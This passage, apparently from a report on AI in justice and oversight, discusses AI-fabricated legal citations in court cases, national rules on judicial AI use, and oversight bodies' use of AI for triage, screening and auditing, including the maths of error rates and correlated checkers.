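In *FJL v TGO* (2026), Judge Wright and a colleague considered the order correct on the facts and dismissed the father's appeal without discussing AI. Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately about the false references. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to explain himself. She applied the real law to the facts and also concluded that the children should stay at their school.

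Opperman added that if a machine had really made the decision, the father would have lost his constitutional right to have a court decide. She planned to refer the matter to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, for investigation. The judicial complaints body has dealt with acting judges before, but it may struggle to act once a temporary appointment ends. The Council's power over a lawyer continues for as long as the lawyer practises.

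India's Supreme Court was much stricter in a ruling the same month, which Opperman quotes. It declared that a decision relying on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". Courts must set such a decision aside even if the fake material did not affect the result.

The Indian rule gives judges a strong reason to check every citation, but the parties suffer when a judge fails to. Under that rule, the mother in the South African case would have had to argue the matter again partway through the school year, although the order in her favour was right. The South African approach spared her that delay, but it works only if the appeal court can properly decide the question itself. If the case had depended on which witness to believe, a new hearing would have been safer.

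*The right to a human judge*, by the law firm Webber Wentzel, points out that the father's lawyers found the errors by checking the citations. It adds that South African law provides no way to make a judge disclose how he drafted a ruling. Others are therefore most likely to discover a judge's use of AI when it produces false citations. If a chatbot had written the reasoning and cited genuine cases, the father would have had no evidence of this to show the appeal court.

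### Rules on research, drafting and disclosure

Courts in many countries have begun to write rules for their own use of AI. The rules below all leave the decision to a human judge, but they differ on how the judge may use AI to prepare it and whom she has to tell about that use.

| | Research | Drafting | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts (interim guidance) | Allowed, with local limits | Allowed, with local limits | Users should consider it |
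| England and Wales | Only as a reminder of familiar law | Summaries and memos allowed, legal analysis not recommended | No general duty for judges or lawyers |
| India (draft) | Allowed, normally with verification | Allowed, but not to decide the case | Lawyers must disclose AI use in filings |
| South Africa (no national policy yet) | Johannesburg warns acting judges not to rely on AI for citations | Permitted uses still to be defined | No procedure for judges |

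The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts describes the US guidance of 31 July 2025 as temporary guideposts while the courts develop permanent policies. In June 2026 each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own AI policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). Individual judges also set rules for their own offices. Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* describes a survey in which about a third of judges allowed AI and nearly a quarter had no official policy. The same filing may therefore go to a judge whose clerks use AI or to one who forbids it, and the parties may not know which.

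The survey also found that 61% of judges had not been offered AI training or did not know whether any was offered. This gap is worrying because the Pakistani results showed that training influenced both how much judges used the tool and what they used it for.

The English guidance, last updated in October 2025, is more specific about tasks. It warns that public chatbots do not produce convincing legal analysis. It also describes AI as a poor way to find new information that the judge can't verify, but accepts it as a reminder of material she would recognise as correct. Lord Justice Birss used ChatGPT in the second way in 2023, when he asked it to summarise an area of law he already knew. He used the result in a judgment and called the tool "jolly useful". A judge new to that area might not have been able to tell whether the summary was right.

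On 9 October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* added principles for senior judges and officials who decide which tools to adopt. AI is to support judges without replacing them, under strict safeguards and after robust testing. The statement complements the 2025 guidance, which individual judges still have to follow when they use the tools.

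India's draft rules would go further in some respects, if they come into force. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) were open for public comment until 15 July, and Jagran's Hindi-language report on AI in Indian courts (2026) still called them a draft in November. The draft provides for a public framework of audits, a register of AI systems and a database of incidents. It would also prevent officials from blaming their own wrong decisions on something a chatbot made up.

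The Indian draft allows AI for research, drafting and translation, but forbids its use for reaching judgments, setting sentences or determining whether a witness is credible, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). Users must take reasonable care to verify AI outputs, but the responsible officer may waive verification if she records her reasons in writing. This exception is hard to reconcile with the draft's definition of "human-in-the-loop", which makes human verification mandatory. It would also be risky for a judge to use, because if the unchecked output contained a fake precedent, the Supreme Court's July ruling would require another court to throw out her decision.

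South Africa's judiciary resolved in 2026 to adopt a policy that separates administrative uses of AI from its use in judging and lists allowed and prohibited uses. Until the policy is in place, the Johannesburg court warns new acting judges not to rely on AI for citations, case summaries or unverified sources. The warning about summaries is stricter than the English approach.

The differences over disclosure are the hardest to reconcile. Judges in England are personally responsible for their judgments and do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind them, including any use of AI or drafting by a human assistant. Lawyers in England do not normally have to mention AI either, provided they have used it responsibly. In India, draft Supreme Court regulations would require lawyers to tell the court when they use AI for pleadings or evidence, as Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can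 use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* reports. The court could then ask which tools they used and how extensively, according to The Federal's *Supreme Court draft AI rules mandate disclosure of AI use*.

People would soon learn very little from a bare statement that a judge or lawyer used AI, because it would appear on almost everything. Disclosure is more useful when it includes something the other side can check, such as the summary that the judge read.

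According to Mehmood and colleagues, a 2025 report to the UN General Assembly on AI in judicial systems stresses that judges should remain responsible for judicial AI and receive training in it. The report sets no binding rules. It also cites the Pakistani experiment as the kind of study that could objectively show how AI affects judges' productivity and the quality of their rulings. The results so far provide much more evidence about productivity than about quality.

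### Lawyers as the first reviewers

Courts rely on lawyers to be the first to check any AI-generated text in the documents they file. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London considered two claims in which this check had failed. In one, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five invented cases against a London council. In the other, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research, and his solicitor had relied on it instead of checking it.

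The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It warned that lawyers who cite false cases could face contempt proceedings or, at worst, a police investigation. It also found that guidance alone was not enough, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps. For example, a reminder to check citations does not help a junior lawyer who has no access to a proper legal database.

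The UK's Upper Tribunal has since tried to make the check harder to skip. In 2026 it introduced a statement of truth for immigration cases, in which lawyers confirm that the cases they cite exist, can be found under the references given and support the argument. Each part addresses a different error. A search would show that *Lubbe v Volkswagon* doesn't exist, and following the reference would show that a real case has been given the wrong number. Someone has to read a genuine case to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

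A lawyer can sign the statement without reading anything, just as a caseworker can give her approval without opening the file. But a lawyer who has signed can't claim she thought someone else had checked. An honest but hurried lawyer can also learn from the statement exactly what to do before she files.

Liu and colleagues counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of such cases. These cases take up court time even when someone catches the error. For example, the English judge Grimshaw (2026) had to give a separate judgment on a solicitor's use of AI after the issue arose at an appeal hearing in March.

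False citations do the most damage when they end up in a ruling. In *Gummadi Usha Rani*, an Indian trial court relied on precedents that AI had fabricated, according to Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts*. Normally, the filing lawyer, the opposing lawyer and the judge each have a chance to catch a false citation. Suppose the filing lawyer removes 90 of 100 invented cases, the opposing lawyer catches 60% of the rest, and the judge catches 60% of what then remains. One or two will end up in a ruling. If the opponent has no lawyer and checks nothing, four will. These rates are illustrative, but courts should be especially careful with citations when only one side has a lawyer.

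When a judge introduces an invented case herself, neither side can object before she rules. For this reason, Opperman considers invented authorities more serious in a judgment than in a lawyer's argument. A judge who finds an important case through AI can reduce the risk by naming it at the hearing and inviting both sides to comment.

### People without a lawyer

People without lawyers may gain more from AI than anyone else in court. Daily Maverick's *One hand gives justice and the other takes it away* (2026) describes a South African named Makunga, who represented himself after his attorneys left his case. His written arguments cited extensive case law, and he said he had prepared them with Google. The judge said that he had seen worse from trained advocates and that lawyers should watch out for AI. Whatever tools Makunga used, he presented legal arguments that he could not have paid someone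 to write.

AI can also get people who represent themselves into trouble. An English judge absolved a mother who had represented herself and used AI of any intention to mislead the court, according to the Law Society Gazette's *London court absolves mother after AI use*. He accepted that AI could help people prepare their cases, but warned that it was not an infallible source of law. A statement of truth designed for lawyers would be unfair to someone in her position, who may have no access to a legal database and no training in reading judgments.

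English judges who suspect that a litigant without a lawyer has used a chatbot may ask what checks the litigant made, and should explain that litigants are responsible for what they submit. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary recognises that a chatbot may be their only source of advice. A court could help them more by checking every citation when a document is filed and asking about any it can't find. The litigant could then correct a false reference before the hearing and avoid losing the judge's trust.

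Easier drafting also produces more documents. Some of the 13 US judges interviewed worried that people who represent themselves would submit far more filings. Courts would then need more time to read, and might turn to AI summaries. The judge could end up reading only a shortened version of a case that a person had finally managed to put in writing.

### Weighing delay against wrong rulings

Delay can deny people their rights, just as a wrong decision can. A claimant who waits three years for a disability allowance has to live without it, and witnesses forget what they saw. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights therefore guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. In Pakistan, 2.26 million cases were pending in 2024, about 82% of them in the trial courts. If courts there refused to use AI, many people would be left waiting.

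Faster decisions can also hide a rise in wrong rulings. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a year and gets 100 of them wrong. With AI, it decides 6.3% more cases, as in the Pakistani estimate, but its error rate rises from 10% to 11%. It now gives about 946 correct rulings a year, 46 more than before, and 117 wrong ones, 17 more than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm waiting causes and whether the losing parties can appeal. A wrong deportation ruling can put a life in danger, which is a more serious harm than the interest someone may lose when a ruling on an unpaid invoice is late.

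The court in this example could reach an error rate of about 15% before the number of correct rulings fell below 900. By then, the number of wrong rulings would have risen by more than 60%, but a ministry that counted only resolved cases would still report the same 6.3% improvement. A court that introduces AI to reduce its backlog should therefore re-examine a sample of its rulings, starting before it adopts the tool to have a baseline.

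Courts can also save time on work that is easy to check, such as transcription, translation of routine letters and procedural histories. These tasks take hours but do not require a judge to weigh evidence. Some judges will want more help than that, and they have a reason to, since GPT-5 applied one legal rule more consistently than federal judges did in Posner and Saran's experiments. But in an appeal like Mrs Lind's, most of the judges' work is finding out what happened to her, and the evidence for that is in the file.

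## Oversight bodies that use AI to supervise others

An oversight body supervises other institutions. Examples include reviewing courts, data protection authorities, ombudsmen and audit offices. An ombudsman's investigator who opens Mrs Lind's file can find the missing medical letter as easily as a caseworker could, but oversight bodies can open only a small share of the files. In the 2014 and 2015 financial years, the US Social Security Administration checked 1.6% of successful benefit appeals before paying the claimants, according to its inspector general's audit, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software* (2019).

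The workload of oversight bodies is also growing, partly because of AI. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before. Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that the office attributed the rise partly to AI tools suggesting the ombudsman to people who ask for help with the EU administration. In US federal courts, people without a lawyer long brought about 11% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. *Pro Se Automation* found that their share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year.

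An oversight body could use AI to sort complaints, search records, screen decisions for likely unlawfulness, or test the AI system of the body it supervises. This fits Gaube and colleagues' definition of human oversight, which allows technology to support the people who oversee. The risks depend on the task. Sorting a complaint wrongly may only delay it, but if a screening tool misses an unlawful decision, that decision may remain in force permanently.

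### Sorting complaints and filings

US federal appeals courts use software to check whether briefs, the parties' written arguments, follow the court's rules. The Fifth Circuit developed one such program, and the Sixth Circuit adopted a customised version (SoCal Appellate, 2025). *Brief QC overview* (2025) explains that the Sixth Circuit had issued more than 700 notices about deficient filings in 2024, which delayed cases.

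A lawyer who uploads a brief now sees a list of likely faults and can correct them or file anyway. The Sixth Circuit's *Brief QC Program* (2025) warns that the software sometimes flags correct items and misses some problems, so clerks still review briefs by hand. At the Fifth Circuit, too, a clerk decides whether to reject a brief.

The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check tens of thousands of documents in this way, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story. The courts' descriptions contain no error rates, and no published count appears to show whether deficiency notices have fallen since 2024. The risk is fairly low because a clerk can quickly see whether a brief has a table of contents. But the software checks the parties' paperwork, not the rulings under appeal, so even excellent results would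 be weak evidence that AI can find unlawful decisions.

Ombudsmen use AI at a similar stage. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman uses it to write a short summary of each complaint, which helps staff choose the right team and find the most urgent cases. The office never uses these summaries to decide what action to take. But if a summary omits an urgent fact, such as an imminent eviction, an investigator may see the complaint too late to help.

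The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which handles complaints about the UK government and the English health service, promises in its *AI ethics and transparency policy* (2026) that caseworkers will decide every complaint that passes triage, the first sorting stage. The promise does not cover complaints rejected at triage. An ombudsman could protect the people who made them by having a member of staff read each complaint before rejecting it.

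Other offices are more cautious. Australia's Tax Ombudsman uses AI in complaints only to keep people informed of progress and to transcribe calls, according to its *AI transparency statement* (2026). Canada's Information Commissioner, whose staff sort more than 6,000 complaints a year by hand, told members of parliament that her office was looking at testing AI triage (openparliament.ca). Apolitical's *AI assisted screening of citizen complaints and requests* describes a screening pilot at one ombudsperson's office that costs about $30 a month and has staff review every output. It says the pilot has "significant potential" but gives no measured results. The price is therefore a small obstacle, but to find out whether the sorting works, an office would have to pay people to sort a sample of the same complaints independently.

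### Searching records

People without lawyers brought 49% of the Ninth Circuit's appeals last year, and many of their documents were handwritten. The court uses AI to turn these into readable text. InternetUA reports that Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the federal courts' working group on AI, said this saves staff time and improves access to justice. That is plausible, since judges need to be able to read an argument to respond to it. There are no accuracy figures for this use either, and one misread date could make an appeal look late. Staff should keep the scan with the typed version and check the scan before relying on a date or quotation.

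*What's New in the Clerk's Office?* (Cayce, 2026) describes more ambitious uses at the Fifth Circuit, where Cayce is the clerk of court. To find out whether a judge has a conflict of interest, staff used to compare the names in a case with court databases by hand, which sometimes took hours. AI now produces a table of exact and approximate matches in seconds, and a clerk decides what to do about them. It also summarises requests for more time, and the court plans to use it to check briefs' claims about the trial record against the record itself. This planned use is the closest to the check that Mrs Lind needs, because it tests a text against its sources.

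Cayce writes that the answers about requests for more time are "consistently" accurate, but he gives no numbers. His sample summary of an appeal about a student drag show dates the lower court's ruling to March 2023, but the court ruled in September 2023. A note underneath states that no person has reviewed the text and that readers should verify anything critical. The wrong month probably made no difference to the appeal, but it shows why accuracy should be measured by counting errors rather than judged from a general impression.

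### Screening decisions for likely errors

The best published results on screening come from the US Social Security Administration. Its administrative law judges hear benefit appeals, and the staff who review their rulings built a program called Insight. It used language-processing technology older than today's chatbots to flag contradictions and likely breaches of agency policy. An analyst looked at the flags and recommended upholding the ruling, changing it or sending it back.

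The agency studied about 50,000 cases over five months. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. The Insight users' cases took 4.7 days less, and superiors returned 12.6% of them for more work, compared with 21.5% of the other analysts' cases. In a second study, more than 86% of two kinds of flag were correct.

These results are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and the more careful ones may have been more eager to try it. SSA OIG also found that the agency had stopped tracking performance after the first five months because staff had to update the reports by hand. The agency's policy department had never confirmed that the flags matched its rules.

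Insight examined the text of a ruling. It could detect that a judge called an illness severe on one page and ignored it on another, but Mrs Lind's refusal contains no such contradiction. A screening tool would have to compare the refusal with the file to find the fault in her case.

Suppose an oversight body uses an AI tool to check 100,000 decisions, of which 2% are unlawful. The tool flags 90% of the unlawful decisions and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones. It therefore flags 1,800 of the 2,000 unlawful decisions and 4,900 of the 98,000 lawful ones, or 6,700 in total. Only about 27% of the flagged decisions are unlawful, and the tool misses 200 unlawful decisions.

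As before, *p* is the share of decisions that are wrong and *d* is the catch rate, here that of the tool. If *a* is the share of lawful decisions that it flags by mistake, the share of flagged decisions that are really unlawful is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

The result depends heavily on how common unlawful decisions are, even if the tool itself stays the same.

| Unlawful before screening | Decisions flagged | Flagged decisions that are unlawful | Unlawful decisions missed |
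|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13,500 | 67% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 6,700 | 27% | 200 |
| 0.5% | 5,425 | 8% | 50 |

In the 2% case, an authority that treated every flag as proof would wrongly condemn almost three in four of the flagged decisions. The tool is still very useful for choosing which decisions people should read. At half an hour per file, reading the 6,700 flagged decisions takes 3,350 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take 50,000. If reviewers catch 60% of the unlawful decisions they read, they find 1,080 among the flagged decisions, compared with about 80 in a random sample of the same size.

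In this example, the reviewers also miss more unlawful decisions than the tool does. They read 720 without noticing the fault, and the tool fails to flag another 200. A body with this tool would gain more by giving its reviewers extra time than by buying a slightly better tool. It would still need to check a fairly large random sample of unflagged decisions, because a sample of 1,000 would on average include only two of the 200.

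These rates are assumptions, and measuring them requires past decisions correctly labelled as lawful or unlawful. Court rulings are an obvious source of these labels, but they can be wrong. For example, a tool trained on the older Dutch rulings on childcare benefits would have accepted the harsh repayment demands as lawful.

### Testing another body's AI system

An oversight body can also examine the AI system instead of its individual decisions. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine algorithms used by government bodies against a framework of basic requirements and found that six fell short. AI could extend such audits by producing and comparing many more test cases than people could write.

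For example, an audit office could take 500 closed benefit files and make two versions of each, one with the medical letters in English and one with them in Polish. It would run both versions through the benefits office's chatbot and count how many summaries of each version mention the decisive letter. People can define what counts as a mention, and a second AI system can do most of the counting.

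The second system is less reliable when it has to judge which of two summaries is better. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) lists three biases that earlier research found in AI evaluators. They may favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because it comes from their own model family. If an audit office used one company's model to compare that company's chatbot with a competitor's, the result could therefore be biased.

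The paper proposes a correction that adjusts the evaluator's confidence until it matches human preferences within particular groups of comparisons, such as those where one answer is much longer. In tests on five datasets, this reduced the known biases and made the evaluator more accurate. The method needs a set of comparisons that people have already judged, so it reduces human work but doesn't eliminate it. An audit office would also have to ask those people which letter is correct and show them the case file. Without Mrs Lind's file, they might well prefer her courteous refusal to a clumsy but correct letter.

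### What Article 77 lets rights authorities demand

To test a system or examine how an office used it, an outside body needs information from the people who run it. Article 77 of the AI Act gives the power to obtain such information to public bodies that supervise or enforce fundamental rights under EU law, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the first part of the Article in July 2026.

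Suppose an equality body suspects that the benefits chatbot overlooks letters in foreign languages. It can request any information or documentation that exists under the Act, if it needs the material for its work within its jurisdiction. This could include the provider's technical documentation, the system's logs and the office's fundamental rights impact assessment. The equality body sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must, if necessary, obtain the material from the provider or the office "without undue delay". The material must be in accessible language and machine-readable, so the equality body can search it with software.

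Article 77 lets the equality body ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system if the documents do not show whether anyone has breached fundamental rights law. The July amendment did not change this power. It gives the equality body a legal way to seek the experiment with English and Polish letters, even if the benefits office is unwilling to cooperate.

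Under the old wording, a rights authority only had to inform the market surveillance authority of its request. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists Article 77 among the safeguards that the amendment weakens or complicates. The extra step can slow an investigation, particularly if the market surveillance authority has few staff or other priorities. But a small equality body gains the help of an authority with technical knowledge and the power to enforce the Act. Under the amendment, the equality body also keeps any powers it has under national law, which it may need to obtain material outside the AI Act, such as a manager's email setting the target of 80 letters a day.

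Article 77 will be of limited use until December 2027, when the documentation duties for the listed high-risk uses begin. Even then, if a provider considers its summariser exempt, authorities will have little to request beyond the provider's reasons for the exemption.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises, mainly those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can inspect premises, order a company to give access to a system and explain it, and require the company to keep relevant data. The power to require data retention can matter a great deal, because companies have often routinely deleted old records by the time an investigation starts.

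### The records a court needs

A court reviewing a decision has its own powers to demand evidence, but the benefits office can't hand over what it never recorded or has deleted. Under Article 26(6) of the AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must keep the automatically generated logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. This duty also starts in December 2027 for the listed uses.

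The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. Mr Holm's appeal against the loss of his allowance took eight months, so an office that kept the logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them two months before the hearing. Keeping them until every appeal deadline has passed, and longer if someone has appealed, would be safer. Data protection law limits how long an office may keep personal data without a reason, but a pending appeal is a good reason.

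For most systems, the Act does not prescribe exactly what the logs must contain. A log might show that the chatbot processed Mrs Lind's claim at 10.42 without preserving the summary it wrote. To review the decision properly, a court would need:

- the file as the chatbot received it, including any page that failed to upload;
- the office's instructions to the chatbot and the version of the model;
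- the summary, recommendation and draft as the caseworker saw them;
- a record of which documents she opened, what she changed and why;
- the final decision and the reasons the office sent to Mrs Lind.

A judge can use the first and third of these to see that the second doctor's letter was in the file but not in the summary. The record of what the caseworker opened helps show whether she read the letter anyway. The court can then decide whether she considered the evidence and whether a person really made the decision.

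The office can't recreate these records later by asking the chatbot again, because the chatbot may answer differently and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time of an appeal. If the original summary is gone, Mrs Lind could lose her best evidence through no fault of her own. A court could draw conclusions against the office from the missing records, which would give other offices a reason to keep better ones.

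### When two checkers miss the same errors

Two checks protect people much better than one if the second catches what the first misses. Suppose a person and an AI checker both examine every decision, and the person misses 30% of errors while the AI misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 30% × 20% = 6% of errors. The real figure may be higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch and a person who sees the AI's verdict first may accept it.

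Let *h* be the share of errors that the person misses, *m* the share that the AI misses, and *r* the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one tells us nothing about the other. The share that both miss is:

*hm* + *r*√(*h*(1 − *h*)*m*(1 − *m*))

With *h* = 0.3, *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, this is 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15%. Of 2,000 unlawful decisions, about 300 would get past both checkers, compared with 120 if their mistakes were independent. If the correlation rose to about 0.76, the person would miss everything that the AI missed, and 400 would get through, the same number as with the AI alone.

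As with two human reviewers, the correlation should be lower if the person and the AI both work from the original file and the person forms a view before seeing the AI's verdict.

An oversight body's AI checker may also miss a chatbot's errors because it makes the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They did so substantially more often when they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. The rate was also higher for more accurate models, so an authority can't solve the problem just by buying the best model from another company.

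*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers might have been in the models' training data hardly changed the figure. The 0.77 cannot be used directly in the formula above, because the formula concerns missed errors in decisions, not the size of forecasting errors. Still, the result suggests that asking three models instead of one adds less information than it seems to, and that a second person may add more.

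The SSA's use of Insight shows another way checks can lose their independence. The reviewers had built the program for their own work, but the agency then gave it to the staff who drafted the rulings and required them to use it for appeals that claimants had fully won. If a drafter corrects every fault that Insight flags, a reviewer who runs the same program will see no flags. The drafts may be better, but the program can no longer help the reviewer find their remaining faults. An oversight body should therefore keep some tests that the bodies it supervises cannot run in advance.

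### Dependence, confidentiality and reasons

An oversight body that rents an AI system may come to depend on a company it has to supervise. If a data protection authority investigated the provider of the model that sorts the complaints it receives, the provider could raise the price, change the model or end the service. The authority might also hesitate to impose a measure that would disrupt its own work.

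It can reduce this dependence by running an open model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers. The company that developed the model can't then change or withdraw it. The Fifth Circuit has done this in part, using three in-house systems alongside a Microsoft service for the US government. Running a model in-house requires technical staff, whom a small ombudsman may be unable to afford. Several ombudsmen could share a system, as the appeals courts share their program for checking briefs, but they would then all miss whatever problems the system misses. Whatever system an authority uses, its staff should practise working without it, so that they can continue their work if it becomes unavailable.

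Confidentiality is harder to protect when files leave an oversight body's own systems. Canada's Information Commissioner cited the risk of exposing protected information as a reason for caution. The Fifth Circuit gives its AI systems only public documents and keeps sealed or sensitive matters out. This rule suits a court with many public filings, but it would prevent an ombudsman from using AI on benefit claims, almost all of which contain private information. For those, the ombudsman needs a system that it controls, with limits on who can open each file and a record of who did. A rights authority that obtains a company's documents under Article 77 must also keep them confidential, so its staff can't paste them into a public chatbot.

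Using AI may also make it harder for an oversight body to explain its decisions. A court that overturns a decision because the official's reasons were inadequate can hardly justify its own ruling with a score. Oversight bodies should treat a flag as a reason to open a file and base any finding on what a person reads in it. If a tool flags the refusal of Mrs Lind's allowance, the investigator's report should cite the second doctor's letter and the rule that entitles her to the allowance, so that anyone can check the reasoning without knowing how the tool works.

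This answer does not help the people whose decisions the tool never flags, since nobody writes reasons for not inspecting those decisions. The gap is tolerable when an authority chooses which decisions to inspect on its own initiative, because it has always had to leave most of them unread. People who have complained are in a different position. If an ombudsman closes Mrs Lind's complaint because a tool rated her refusal as probably lawful, neither of the two public bodies she asked for help has read her file.
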